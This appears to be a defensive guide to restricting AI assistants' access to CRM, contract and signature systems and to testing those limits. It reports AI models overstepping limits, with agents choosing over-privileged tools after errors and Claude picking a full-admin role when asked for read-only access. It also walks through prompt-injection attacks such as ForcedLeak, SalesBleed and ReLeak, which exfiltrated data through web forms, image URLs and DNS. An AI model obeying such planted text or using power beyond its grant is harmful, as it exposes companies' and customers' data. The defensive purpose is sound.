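Anthropic's documents list three requirements for a member of staff to use a connector. An owner of the company's Claude account has to enable the connector for the organisation, the person's role has to include it, and the person has to link their own account. None of these depends on which plugin the person is using, so PromptArmor's warning holds for any connector that meets all three. For some connectors, the company can also link everyone's accounts centrally, which meets the third requirement automatically when each person first logs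 in.

Suppose the example company enables the CRM connector for its sellers and adds lawyers to the same role so that they can look up annual fees. When a lawyer then asks Claude to review a contract, Claude can access everything she can open in the CRM. The company can fix this by giving lawyers a separate role without the connector and having the CRM send annual fees to the contract system. A company that doesn't need a connector can remove it, and according to PromptArmor the legal plugin keeps working without it. Companies can also give part of a task, such as extracting one clause, to a helper agent with fewer tools.

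Checking each permission separately can still miss a problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that agents can combine permissions that look harmless individually. Suppose the legal assistant may read contracts and save summaries to the customer's CRM record, and the sales assistant may read CRM records but not contracts. The sales assistant can still learn what the contracts contain by reading the summaries. Parisel's method treats one agent's ability to write where another reads as a possible path of influence, and it flags paths that span sensitive parts of the company. The paper works through an illustration and doesn't measure how often this happens in real companies. But a company can easily do the basic check by hand, by listing every place an assistant can write and who and what reads it.

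### Barriers between clients

Law firms have to keep each client's information separate from other clients as well as from outsiders. Vaquill's *Law Firm-Client Collaboration With AI*, from a company that sells such software, gives the example of a paralegal who has access to twelve matters and accidentally runs a query against the wrong one. Encryption, security audits and inherited permissions don't prevent this. An ethical wall stops an assistant from showing lawyers files they are barred from seeing, but this paralegal is allowed to open all twelve matters. If she asks for "the indemnity wording we agreed last time", the assistant could return wording agreed for another client.

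In Claude for Legal, Anthropic's *matter-workspace*, a set of written instructions for Claude, gives each matter its own folder so that context from one doesn't leak into another. It is off by default, and lawyers at firms with many clients can turn it on during setup. The related instructions in Anthropic's *amendment-history* prohibit Claude from reading another matter's files unless someone has turned on a setting that allows it. This is still an instruction to the model, with the weakness already described, but it should reduce ordinary mix-ups. Where a leak would be serious, the firm should also set the document system to give the assistant access to only one matter at a time.

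The default makes sense for a company's own legal department, which has a single client. But the department still holds other companies' secrets, and one customer's confidential discount could turn up as a precedent in a negotiation with that customer's competitor. The company could put useful precedents into the playbook, with names and prices removed, instead of letting the assistant search all past contracts.

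### Privilege

Privilege is a reason to be especially careful about letting an assistant read legal advice. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. A client can lose these protections by disclosing the material to the wrong people, and lawyers have worried that sharing it with an AI provider could count as such a disclosure.

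In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a federal court in New York held that a criminal defendant's use of a consumer AI account without his lawyers' involvement was not protected. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* lists four later decisions, from courts in Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York, that protected litigation preparation done with AI. Each held that putting material into an AI tool does not by itself waive the protection. In the Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X*, the court approved an order that lets the parties upload confidential material if the provider's contract bars the provider from training on the data and from keeping or disclosing more than the service requires.

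Anthropic sells to lawyers and has an interest in reading the cases this way, though it acknowledges that none of them comes from an appeals court. The cases also concern litigation, which an ordinary sales contract usually doesn't involve, so a company using the assistant for contract work would have to rely on attorney-client privilege. Still, the decisions give that company a good reason to use a business account with confidentiality terms and to forbid staff from pasting legal advice into their personal accounts.

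For a sales team, the assistant's output is probably the larger risk. Suppose a company lawyer has written that the customer would likely win a claim over last year's outage, so the company should give way on the liability cap. The assistant puts this into a meeting brief, which the seller forwards to the customer. The company has now shown its legal advice to the other side, and no promise from the AI provider can undo that. Anthropic notes that the Michigan court distinguished disclosure to an adversary, which can waive work-product protection, from disclosure to a third party with a duty of confidentiality, which typically does not.

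The *amendment-history* instructions deal with this by treating Claude's output as having the same privileged status as its sources and putting a warning at the top. Keeping legal advice out of the sales assistant's data is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the reader noticing a warning.

### Testing the limit

To test the stage-suggestion limit, an administrator can create a fake deal that belongs to another seller, with an unusual customer name and an amount of $73,219. She logs in as an ordinary seller and asks the assistant about the deal by name. Then she asks indirectly, such as by requesting the largest deals closing this month or the total value of the pipeline. If the total goes up by $73,219 when she adds the fake deal, the assistant is using a record it should not be able to read.

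A polite refusal is weak evidence that the assistant can't read a record. The assistant may have retrieved the record and declined to repeat it, in which case another seller might get it by wording the request differently. The administrator should check the log for a search that returned nothing.

The other two arrangements need slightly different tests. With a service account, she should ask as the least privileged person who can reach the assistant. With access for a single task, she should ask again after the task has closed, to check that the access has ended. She should repeat the tests whenever the company enables a new connector, because it may give existing tasks access to more data.

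### The Salesloft Drift theft

These tests cover people who question the assistant. A thief who has the assistant's credentials doesn't need to ask it anything.

Drift is an AI chatbot, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies can connect to Salesforce. It connected with access tokens, which let one program into another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an investigation by Google's security teams, found that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from about 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attacker counted each company's accounts, deals, users and support cases, retrieved user and case records, and then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud service. Salesloft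 and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

Larsen told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Google knew of at least 700 victims. One was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which said in its own report that hundreds of other companies were also affected. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. The attack also reached services other than Salesforce. Drift offered integrations with 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop, and Larsen and colleagues found that on 9 August the attacker had used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

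The attack didn't require any error by the chatbot. The attacker got the data with ordinary queries, so making the connection read-only would not have prevented the theft. The attacker's access depended on how much the tokens could read and how long they worked.

Inherited permissions would give only limited protection against stolen tokens. One seller's token at the example company would expose about 30 deals, but the software vendor probably holds tokens for all 40 sellers, so a thief who breaks into the vendor would get all 1,200. Leaving out whole categories of record works better, because a thief can't search support cases for passwords if the connection can't read them. Access that ends with each task would also make a stolen token useless sooner, and Larsen and colleagues advise companies to set time limits on Salesforce sessions. They also tell victims to search their Salesforce records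 for words such as "password", "secret" and "key". A company would do well to run that search before it connects an assistant.

### A contract without its amendment

An administrator who responds to a theft like that by cutting the assistant's data to the minimum can cause expensive mistakes in contract review.

Suppose the customer who pays $85,000 a year signed with the standard liability cap of 12 months' fees, and a later amendment raised the cap to 24 months. The customer now sends a renewal that keeps "the liability terms of the Agreement". The administrator has given the assistant the renewal, the playbook and the original agreement, but not the amendment, which is in another folder. The assistant therefore reports a standard cap of $85,000 instead of the correct $170,000, and sends the renewal to an ordinary lawyer, though the authority table requires a senior one for a 24-month cap.

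The assistant has correctly read every word it was given. A stronger model might detect a reference to a missing amendment and request the document, but it could not work out what the amendment says.

Users are more likely to leave out a needed document when a contract is large. Some deals end up with more than 50 to 75 documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *Practical Tips for Amending Complex Commercial Contracts* (2021), and important agreements often need many amendments over the years. Anthropic wrote the *amendment-history* instructions for this problem. Claude reads the original agreement and its amendments in date order, follows a clause through each change, and quotes the wording that now applies. But the instructions list links to contract databases as "coming soon", so the user has to supply the files. If she leaves out an amendment that changed the clause, Claude may present the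 old wording as current.

Morgan Lewis recommends numbering amendments in chronological order, so a reviewer who has numbers 1 and 3 knows that one is missing. But numbering does not reveal when the latest amendment is missing. The example company therefore has the assistant begin each review by listing the documents it read and their dates, and the lawyer compares this list with the contract database's list.

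Inherited permissions can hide an amendment too. If the lawyer has no access to the folder that holds it, a search returns nothing from that folder, just as it would if the amendment didn't exist. The company could let the assistant see the titles and dates of all the customer's documents, even those it may not open, but a title such as "Draft termination notice" can itself reveal a secret.

Narrow access is a sensible starting point for most data. Anthropic points out that widening access later doesn't disrupt users' work, while removing it breaks what they have built on it. But starting narrow is only safe when people will notice missing data. A seller will soon complain if the assistant can't find her call notes, but a missing amendment will go unnoticed if nobody knows it exists. The example company therefore lets the assistant read the customer's whole contract folder during a review,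 including every amendment, but no other customer's folder. The lawyers keep their advice in a separate folder.

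## Removing the power to change, approve and sign

An assistant that reads a customer's whole contract folder doesn't need the power to change it. A company can remove that power in several places, but only some of those limits still hold when the assistant makes a mistake.

Suppose a seller at the example company asks about a deal, and the assistant wrongly decides to mark it as won. The language model can't edit the CRM directly. It produces a request to use a tool, such as "update deal", with the new stage filled in. The assistant's software may show the seller a confirmation prompt before passing the request on, and the connector's settings determine whether the assistant may use that tool. The CRM then checks whether the account the connector uses may edit the deal. So the company can try to prevent the mistake with an instruction to the model, a confirmation prompt, the connector's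 settings or the account's permissions.

### Instructions to the model

An instruction such as "never edit a deal" is no more binding than one about which data to use. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models 544 tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three of which had more power than it needed. In one task, the model had to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools went through the usual personnel process, while one of the powerful ones wrote directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

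With no instruction about privilege, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool in 16% of tasks and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in 87%. Telling the models to follow least privilege, and to retry at the same level after an error, cut these rates to 4.8% and 69%. When the researchers also labelled each tool with how much power it had, the rates fell to 2.4% and 57%. Newer models may well do better, but even then GPT-5.2 used power it didn't need in 13 of the 544 tasks.

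Two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8% and 6% of tasks when every tool worked the first time, but in 70% and 88% when the ordinary tools failed at first. A company that tests its instruction while all its systems are working may therefore overestimate how well it works.

Instructing the assistant not to take forbidden actions still helps because it attempts them less often. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such instructions should accompany limits enforced outside the model, which work whatever the model attempts.

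### Confirmation prompts and "always allow"

A confirmation prompt gives a person the chance to stop an action, but only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

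The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. But a seller who has confirmed forty correct stage changes also has little reason to read the next prompt closely.

Once a user selects "always allow" for a tool, the prompt stops appearing, so a choice probably made while looking at a harmless request also covers later requests that the user never sees. In Claude Code, 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for system commands or used a mode that skips the prompts. If the prompt was the company's only limit on the assistant, these users removed it without asking anyone.

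Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes an organisation-wide setting that determines whether staff can skip approval for connector tools that write. It is off by default, and while it is off, Cowork ignores users' saved "always allow" choices for those tools. Tools that the connector labels as read-only are exempt. Most custom connectors have no such labels, so users have to approve every search as well. This is the safer way to treat an unlabelled tool, but people get used to approving the extra prompts without reading them.

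OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that members of a company-managed workspace can't choose "always allow" as a lasting setting. An administrator may still be able to let an individual app take all its actions without asking. Workspace Agents, which staff build for themselves in ChatGPT, follow the approval settings their builder chose. The workplace AI company Glean also lets administrators turn off confirmation for changes to Salesforce deals by setting "Run without user confirmation" to "Yes", according to its *Update Salesforce opportunity*. A company that relies on approval prompts therefore has to check whether they appear in each product and each way of running it.

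Prompts are also becoming less common. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace them by default in most Claude apps on several of its plans, including the Team plan for businesses. In the coding study, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But it is designed to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It could easily miss a wrong change to a deal's stage, which looks like ordinary work.

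### Connector settings and account permissions

Connector settings are firmer because ordinary software enforces them. In Claude, an administrator can set a connector's write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Blocking them all keeps the connector read-only, according to Anthropic. ChatGPT has separate switches for read and write actions. If the model tries to use a blocked tool, the software stops it, whether the cause was a misread request from the seller or an instruction hidden in an email.

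These settings apply to only one product. A company might block Claude's connector from writing to its CRM but forget that its sellers also use ChatGPT, which reaches the same CRM through another connector. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that some apps have no separate switches for actions, so the administrator can only allow or disable the whole app.

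Permissions in the source system are even firmer, because they apply to every request that uses the account, whichever product sends it. But an assistant often uses the seller's own account, which must allow her to edit her deals. The company can instead give the assistant a service account that cannot edit anything, or limit what the seller's connection covers. When she connects an assistant, the CRM issues an access token for certain permissions, known as scopes. If these include reading deals but not editing them, the CRM blocks any edit through the assistant, even though the seller could make it herself.

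OpenAI treats these scopes and its own action settings as separate checks, so when an administrator switches off write actions in ChatGPT, the permission the CRM granted earlier stays in place. If another administrator switches them back on, the old permission may still work. To remove the power fully, the company also has to narrow the scopes in the CRM.

An assistant that inherits its user's permissions may also be able to give approvals on that user's behalf. In many CRMs, an approval is a box that somebody ticks on the deal. A seller can't tick the discount box, so an assistant working through the seller's account can't either. A sales manager can, so an assistant that can edit deals through the manager's account may be able to grant discounts. Because the people with the most authority end up with the most powerful assistants, the example company removes write access from its managers'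 connections first, even though managers are often the ones who ask for exceptions.

A person rather than an assistant should also set up these permissions. Anthropic describes a case in which its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mistake.

### The HubSpot connector for ChatGPT

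HubSpot launched its connector for ChatGPT in June 2025. It could retrieve deals, companies, contacts and support tickets, and HubSpot described it as "read access only". It inherited each user's HubSpot permissions. A seller who wanted to act on an answer had to make the change in HubSpot. The connector had no write tools, so a cautious company could approve it without having to block any.

HubSpot later added write access to its ChatGPT connector. Its announcement, *Take Action with ChatGPT*, includes an example prompt for updating a deal to "Closed Won". The same update let ChatGPT read emails, call records, meetings and notes. HubSpot's connector for Claude also gained write access, in a public beta that began on 20 November 2025, according to *Take Action With Claude*.

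By 12 November 2026, when HubSpot last updated its documentation, ChatGPT could create or update about two dozen kinds of item. The ones that matter most for a sales pipeline are these:

| Item in HubSpot | Read | Create and update | Delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Line items (the products and prices on a deal) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Products | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pipelines | Yes | Yes | No |
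| Quotes | Yes | No | No |
| Invoices and orders | Yes | No | No |

Making quotes read-only doesn't fully protect the prices in them. ChatGPT can't change a quote, but it can change a price in the deal's line items, and a seller who later creates a quote from that deal may carry over the wrong price. Write access to pipelines gives ChatGPT more power than write access to deals, because changing a stage can affect every deal in it. ChatGPT can make such a change only if the user has permission to make it, as administrators and some managers do.

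The documentation also warns that the connector's edits skip custom validation rules, including those for pipeline stages. The example company might use such a rule to prevent sellers from moving a deal to "contract sent" before a decision maker has agreed. A seller who tries this in HubSpot gets an error message, but the same change could go through if she asks ChatGPT to make it. This can happen even though the connector stays within her permissions, as HubSpot promises. A company that relies on validation rules should therefore keep the connector from editing deals.

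HubSpot also lets a single request create or update at most 10 records, although a seller with 30 deals could still change all of them in three requests. It advises companies to set write tools to "Needs Approval" and warns that edits may happen without approval if someone chooses "Always allow".

### How a read-only approval goes out of date

If the example company's head of sales operations approved the connector in June 2025 and listed it among approved software as "HubSpot for ChatGPT, read-only", that entry may be wrong a year and a half later, even though the connector has the same name.

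Access could widen without anyone breaking a rule. According to HubSpot, a ChatGPT administrator saw a pop-up about an updated HubSpot app, and one click on "Enable for workspace" approved it for all users. The users then upgraded and reconnected their accounts, and HubSpot told them to select all the permissions needed for the new features. Somebody with the right permissions in HubSpot also had to allow the wider access. Several people had to agree, but each was installing an update and may never have seen the original approval.

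The approval went out of date because it described what the product could do in June 2025. The head of sales operations could instead have listed the permissions she was granting, such as reading deals and contacts, and stated that the connector was not allowed to create or change any record. An administrator who later saw a request for write access could then have checked it against the list.

Where an app supports it, ChatGPT also lets administrators choose whether to enable all actions the app gains in future, only new read actions, or none. Enabling all new actions could allow a read-only connector to write, if the CRM also grants permission. Enabling only new read actions would keep out new write actions, but it could still let in emails and call notes, which the example company had decided to leave out of some tasks. A company that selects its data carefully therefore needs to disable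 all new actions. The setting doesn't affect existing actions, so the administrator also has to switch off any that are unwanted.

### Salesforce's pipeline agent

Salesforce's agent for managing pipelines runs inside the CRM under its own account. Its job is much like the example company's first task. It reads notes, emails and call transcripts, and suggests a stage and a next step for each deal. Because it has a separate account, a company might expect to limit it with permissions alone.

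Salesforce's set-up guide *Autonomous agents to scale your sales team* (June 2025) says that the agent only suggests changes by default, but an administrator can let it make them itself. If the agent has no access to a deal, the guide tells the administrator to add the agent's account to the deal's team with "Read/Write access". It gives no narrower alternative for companies that only want suggestions. In a system set up this way, the account already has write access to the deal, and a product setting stops the agent from using it.

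That setting is easy to change. Salesforce's *Test Your Agent*, a current training exercise, has the learner switch on "Update Fields Autonomously", after which the agent changes stages and next steps without asking. The preceding exercise, *Enable Agentforce Pipeline Management*, includes the same option in a list of six boxes to tick, before the learner has seen any suggestions. This is harmless in a practice system, but an administrator who follows the same steps at work might give the agent a power that the company meant to withhold.

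Since the Summer '26 release, Salesforce administrators can list the fields that the agent may update by itself, while it only suggests changes to the others (Marshall, *Sales Cloud*). *How an AI CRM System Generated 1M+ Recommendations While Maintaining Data Integrity*, by Gong, Shu and Joshi, describes companies that first review the agent's suggestions and then allow automatic updates one field at a time, depending on how sensitive each field is. The example company could let the agent fill in the next step, which is a note to the seller, but only suggest changes to the stage, amount and closing date, because these feed the forecast.

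Microsoft's equivalent for its Dynamics 365 CRM also makes only suggestions by default. According to Microsoft's *Edit AI-powered Data Enrichment settings*, the administrator lists the fields that the agent cannot edit. If the company later adds a field for approved discounts, the agent can presumably edit it until someone remembers to exclude it. Salesforce's list is safer here because the agent cannot edit a new field until someone adds it to the list. But Microsoft also locks certain fields, including the deal's state (open, won or lost), and no administrator can unlock them for the agent.

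The Salesforce agent does much of its reading in the background, with wider access than an ordinary seller has. Gong and colleagues explain that before the system shows a recommendation, it checks whether the user may see the data behind it, and withholds the details if not. This works for suggestions, but an automatic update changes the deal itself, so everyone who can open the deal sees the new stage, including people who couldn't read the email that prompted it. If a deal drops two stages after a confidential call between directors, the seller can guess what kind of call it was.

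Reviewing suggestions takes sellers some time, though probably not much. Gong and colleagues report 1.04 million recommendations a month for 13,000 sellers, or 80 each. If accepting or rejecting each one takes 20 seconds, a seller would spend about 27 minutes a month on them, and all 40 sellers at the example company would spend about 18 hours. Salesforce reports that the agent cuts the time spent on manual updates by 75%. Sellers would keep much of that saving in suggestion mode, since the agent still does the reading and writes the suggestion.

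The company can also try removing the agent account's permission to edit the stage field. If suggestions still appear and sellers can still accept them, the agent should no longer be able to change the stage, even if someone turns on automatic updates by mistake. If the product stops working without that permission, the protection depends on the automatic-update setting, and somebody has to check that setting regularly.

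### From redline to signature

People often say that a contract has "gone out", which could mean that the customer has received either a redline or a final version to sign. The company should give the power to send redlines and the power to send final versions for signature to different accounts.

| Step | What the assistant may do | Account that holds the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft a redline | Suggest edits in a working copy | The assistant's own account |
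| Send the redline to the customer | Prepare the email | The reviewing lawyer's |
| Route the contract for signature | Check names, dates and attachments | A contract administrator's |
| Sign | Nothing | The authorised signatory's |

Drafting is the only step for which the assistant needs write access. Some document systems have a role that lets a user suggest edits but not accept them, so the system's permissions can restrict the assistant to suggestions without relying on a setting in the assistant. The assistant's account should have no write access to the folder of signed contracts, where even a small correction could leave the company with text nobody agreed to.

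A draft redline may contain internal comments, such as a note that the company would accept payment within 60 days if the customer insists. If the assistant could send email, it might reveal that position to the customer before the negotiation began. The company therefore blocks sending in the email connector. The lawyer reads the draft, removes the internal comments, and sends the redline from her own mailbox.

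Routing means loading the agreed contract into an electronic signature service, along with the signatories' names, addresses and signing order. Docusign calls this package an envelope. The work is mostly clerical, so companies may be tempted to automate it. Claude for Legal has separate written instructions for reviewing a contract and for requesting signatures, and PromptArmor notes that the signature instructions tell Claude to "send for execution" through Docusign. Claude could still send an envelope even if a lawyer used only the review instructions, so the administrator has to block the action in the Docusign connector.

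How selectively these powers can be removed depends on the connector. Workato's *Docusign MCP server*, from a company that sells integration software, has separate tools for sending a draft envelope, cancelling one in progress and resending notifications. The *DocuSign MCP connector* from Boomi, which also sells integration software, lets an AI agent create and send envelopes, and add, change or remove recipients. An assistant that can edit recipients could send a contract to the wrong person. Docusign has also built its own connection for products such as Claude, Copilot Studio and ChatGPT. It was in beta testing, according to Docusign's *November 3, 2025 Newsletter* (2025).

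It also matters which user's account sends the documents. Workato describes a type of connection that sends documents from a user's email address without that user logging in, once the user or an account administrator has agreed to it. If the user is the general counsel, a customer could receive a contract from her that she has never seen, and the company would find it hard to disown because of her apparent authority. The example company connects only the contract administrator's account, which has no authority to sign.

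The signatory's account shouldn't be connected to any assistant, and she should sign after the customer does, so that she can still refuse if someone sends out the wrong version by mistake. The contract should also state that it binds neither side until both have signed. Otherwise, the customer might argue that the company made an offer by sending the contract and that the customer accepted it by signing.

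### Testing the forbidden actions

An administrator tests the limits by attempting every forbidden action from the assistant's account and recording which ones the systems block. If the assistant inherits its user's permissions, she repeats the test through a seller's connection, then a lawyer's, then a sales manager's. She uses a fake deal, a fake contract and a fake customer whose email address belongs to the company, so any action that gets through does no damage.

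The tester tries each action in two ways. She first asks the assistant in ordinary words and approves every prompt that appears, to show what happens when a user clicks without reading. She then sends the same request directly to the connector with the assistant's credentials, which bypasses the model. If the assistant declines but the direct request succeeds, the company has been relying on the model to refuse.

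| Forbidden action | What should refuse it |
| --- | --- |
| Move the fake deal to another stage | The CRM, because the connection covers only reading |
| Change a price in the deal's line items | The CRM, for the same reason |
| Approve a discount through the sales manager's connection | The CRM, for the same reason |
| Accept a redline in the fake contract | The document system, because the account may only suggest edits |
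| Email the redline to the fake customer | The email connector, because sending is blocked |
| Send the envelope, or change its recipient | The Docusign connector, because both tools are blocked |
| Sign the contract | Docusign, because the assistant has no access to the signatory's account |

She also tries something that should work, such as reading the fake deal. If the connection is broken, every forbidden action will fail and the limits will appear to work. OpenAI advises administrators to test both a permitted item and a restricted one after changing a policy.

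For each attempt, she writes down the date, the account, the request and the exact response. A permission error from the CRM counts as a refusal, but a refusal in the chat does not, as in the tests of data limits. Vendors' documentation can't replace the test because it can be unclear. For example, HubSpot lists custom objects (record types that a company defines itself) among the items ChatGPT can update, but states further down the same page that they are not yet available.

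The company runs the test before launch and after every product update. It also repeats the test every month, because the head of sales operations may not hear about an update that reaches the ChatGPT administrator. When the company has narrowed an assistant's access, the administrator tests both a new connection and one that a user set up before the change, in case the old one kept its wider permissions.

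If a forbidden action succeeds, the administrator blocks the tool, narrows the permissions and repeats the test. She then checks whether the assistant has changed any real records since the last test in which every forbidden action failed. In HubSpot, she can find ChatGPT's edits in the audit log, which attributes each one to both the user and the connector.

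## When leads and contracts contain instructions for the assistant

An assistant that can't edit a deal or send a contract may still follow an instruction that a stranger typed into a web form. Prompt injections like this are a particular problem in sales and legal work because outsiders write much of what the assistant reads.

A sale often begins with a lead, a possible customer who fills in a form on the company's website. The CRM stores whatever that person typed, usually before any employee has read it. The customer then sends emails, and sellers paste parts of them into their call notes. The contract comes later, and the customer's lawyers may have written all of it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies people with this kind of influence as a separate type of attacker, who only needs to control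 a web page, PDF, email or support ticket that the assistant will read later.

A language model receives the user's request and the documents it retrieves as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that letting retrieved text change the task is often useful. For example, an agent summarising a software issue may find that it depends on another one, and the user may be glad to get a summary of both. Whether a change of task is harmful depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how far the task changes. Contracts make this harder to judge because nearly every clause requires somebody to do something. If the customer wants notices sent to a certain address, for instance, the assistant has to report this without sending a notice there.

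### Three conditions for data theft

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: the assistant has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send data out. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three.

Read-only access to the CRM doesn't prevent data leaks by itself. The assistant can still read private data, and the records still contain text from leads and customers, which can include instructions for the assistant. Data can leave through an email connector, a web search or an image. To display an image from another website, a chat window has to request it from that site, and the address it requests can contain private data. The site's owner can then read that address in the server's log. This can happen without anyone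 changing a record or clicking a link.

Read-only access does prevent some other attacks. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity used specially written CRM entries to make Salesforce's Einstein assistant redirect customer contacts to an attacker's web domains. An assistant without permission to edit contacts couldn't do this. Removing write access also prevents some data leaks, because an attacker might otherwise get the assistant to copy private material to a place that outsiders can see.

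At the example company, the three conditions look different for each task:

| Task | Private data | Text from outsiders | Possible ways out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest a stage for a deal | One seller's 30 or so deals | Customers' emails, pasted into call notes | Links and images in the chat window |
| Forecast the quarter | All 1,200 deals | Very little, because it reads no call notes | Links and images in the report |
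| Compare a contract with the playbook | The playbook and one customer's folder | The contract | Links and images, and the redline that goes back to the customer |

The forecast draws on the most deals but is probably the safest of the three. Some text from outsiders can still get in, for example if the CRM names each deal after the company name that a lead typed into the web form. The administrator can prevent this by replacing deal names with record numbers.

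In the contract task, the playbook's fallback terms are the most important secret to protect, because the customer negotiating the contract is the outsider who would most want to know them.

### ForcedLeak

All three conditions were present in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, when Noma Security found a flaw it named ForcedLeak. Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and disclosed it publicly in September. According to The Hacker News, the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns web forms into CRM records.

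Agentforce treated a stranger's text in the form's description field as instructions. So when an employee asked an ordinary question about the new lead, Agentforce would also carry out the stranger's request for other leads' data.

Salesforce let the agent's chat window load images only from sites on an approved list, which should have prevented data from leaking. But the list still included a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The researchers registered it and received lead data in their own server logs.

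The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, up from an initial 9.1 according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. An attacker could have reached customers' contact details, sales pipeline data and internal communications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The agent didn't have to change any records, so read-only access to the CRM would not have prevented a theft.

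Salesforce took back the expired domain. From 8 September it also stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses not on a list of "Trusted URLs", the news site Salesforce Ben reported. Salesforce's alert described this as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". The changes therefore limited where agents could send data, but didn't make Agentforce any better at telling a lead's text from an employee's request. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that security against prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

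### More ways out

Researchers used web forms to get data out of Agentforce twice more in 2026. In April, Capsule Security described an attack it called PipeLeak, in which the agent retrieved lead records in bulk and emailed them out. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the route for extracting data "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule objected that manual approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent.

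The dispute hardly matters to a company that only wants analysis, because it can remove the email tool. A company that keeps the tool has to rely on approval prompts, which people often don't read.

Capsule found a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the suspicious behaviour, but the data still leaked. Capsule had a commercial interest in both findings, since it published them while launching a product against such attacks (Help Net Security, *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior*, 2026). It rated ShareLeak as critical in its announcement, while Microsoft scored it 7.5, which counts as high. But Microsoft did patch the flaw and give it an official identifier.

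The third attack on Agentforce got around Trusted URLs, the check that Salesforce had added after ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that Zenity's researchers extracted company names and deal sizes in DNS lookups, which computers use to find the server behind a web address. Zenity called the attack SalesBleed and reported it in June 2026, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August. The researchers said they could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach.

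On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs published three more ways to extract data, this time from Microsoft 365 Copilot, under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each attack began with an email that Copilot processed as part of a normal request. In one, Microsoft's Bing fetched an image whose address contained confidential data. In another, Copilot created a document containing a link, and a Microsoft background service opened the link. In the third, data left through the environment where Copilot runs code, which was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. Microsoft patched all three between September and November.

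Microsoft's filter against prompt injection also failed to stop these attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. This is worrying for contract work, because contracts consist largely of business requirements.

An agent that can't send data out may still be able to pass a request to another agent that can. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni tested this in ServiceNow, which companies use to handle support requests. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how, in his test, text in a support ticket led one agent to call on others that could read CRM records and send email. ServiceNow said the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. The example company's list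 of places where its assistants can write should therefore also show which agents each assistant can call on.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers, and Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. They show that the attacks were possible but give little evidence of how often criminals try them, and the thieves in the Drift case didn't need prompt injection.

### Removing one of the conditions

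Willison thinks the assistant's ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. Some products now restrict it by default. Agentforce Coworker, a newer Salesforce assistant, removes web addresses from its answers unless an administrator has listed them as trusted, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. PromptArmor advises administrators to add each address separately, avoid broad patterns that cover sites where anyone can publish, and block images unless the assistant needs to show them.

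The list of trusted domains tends to grow, because a strict list also removes useful links, such as links to the company's own help articles. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that when the control became mandatory, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. An administrator facing many complaints may well approve a whole domain to fix one broken link. An old entry can also become dangerous without anyone editing the list, as ForcedLeak showed. The company should therefore check regularly that each domain still belongs to the organisation it trusted.

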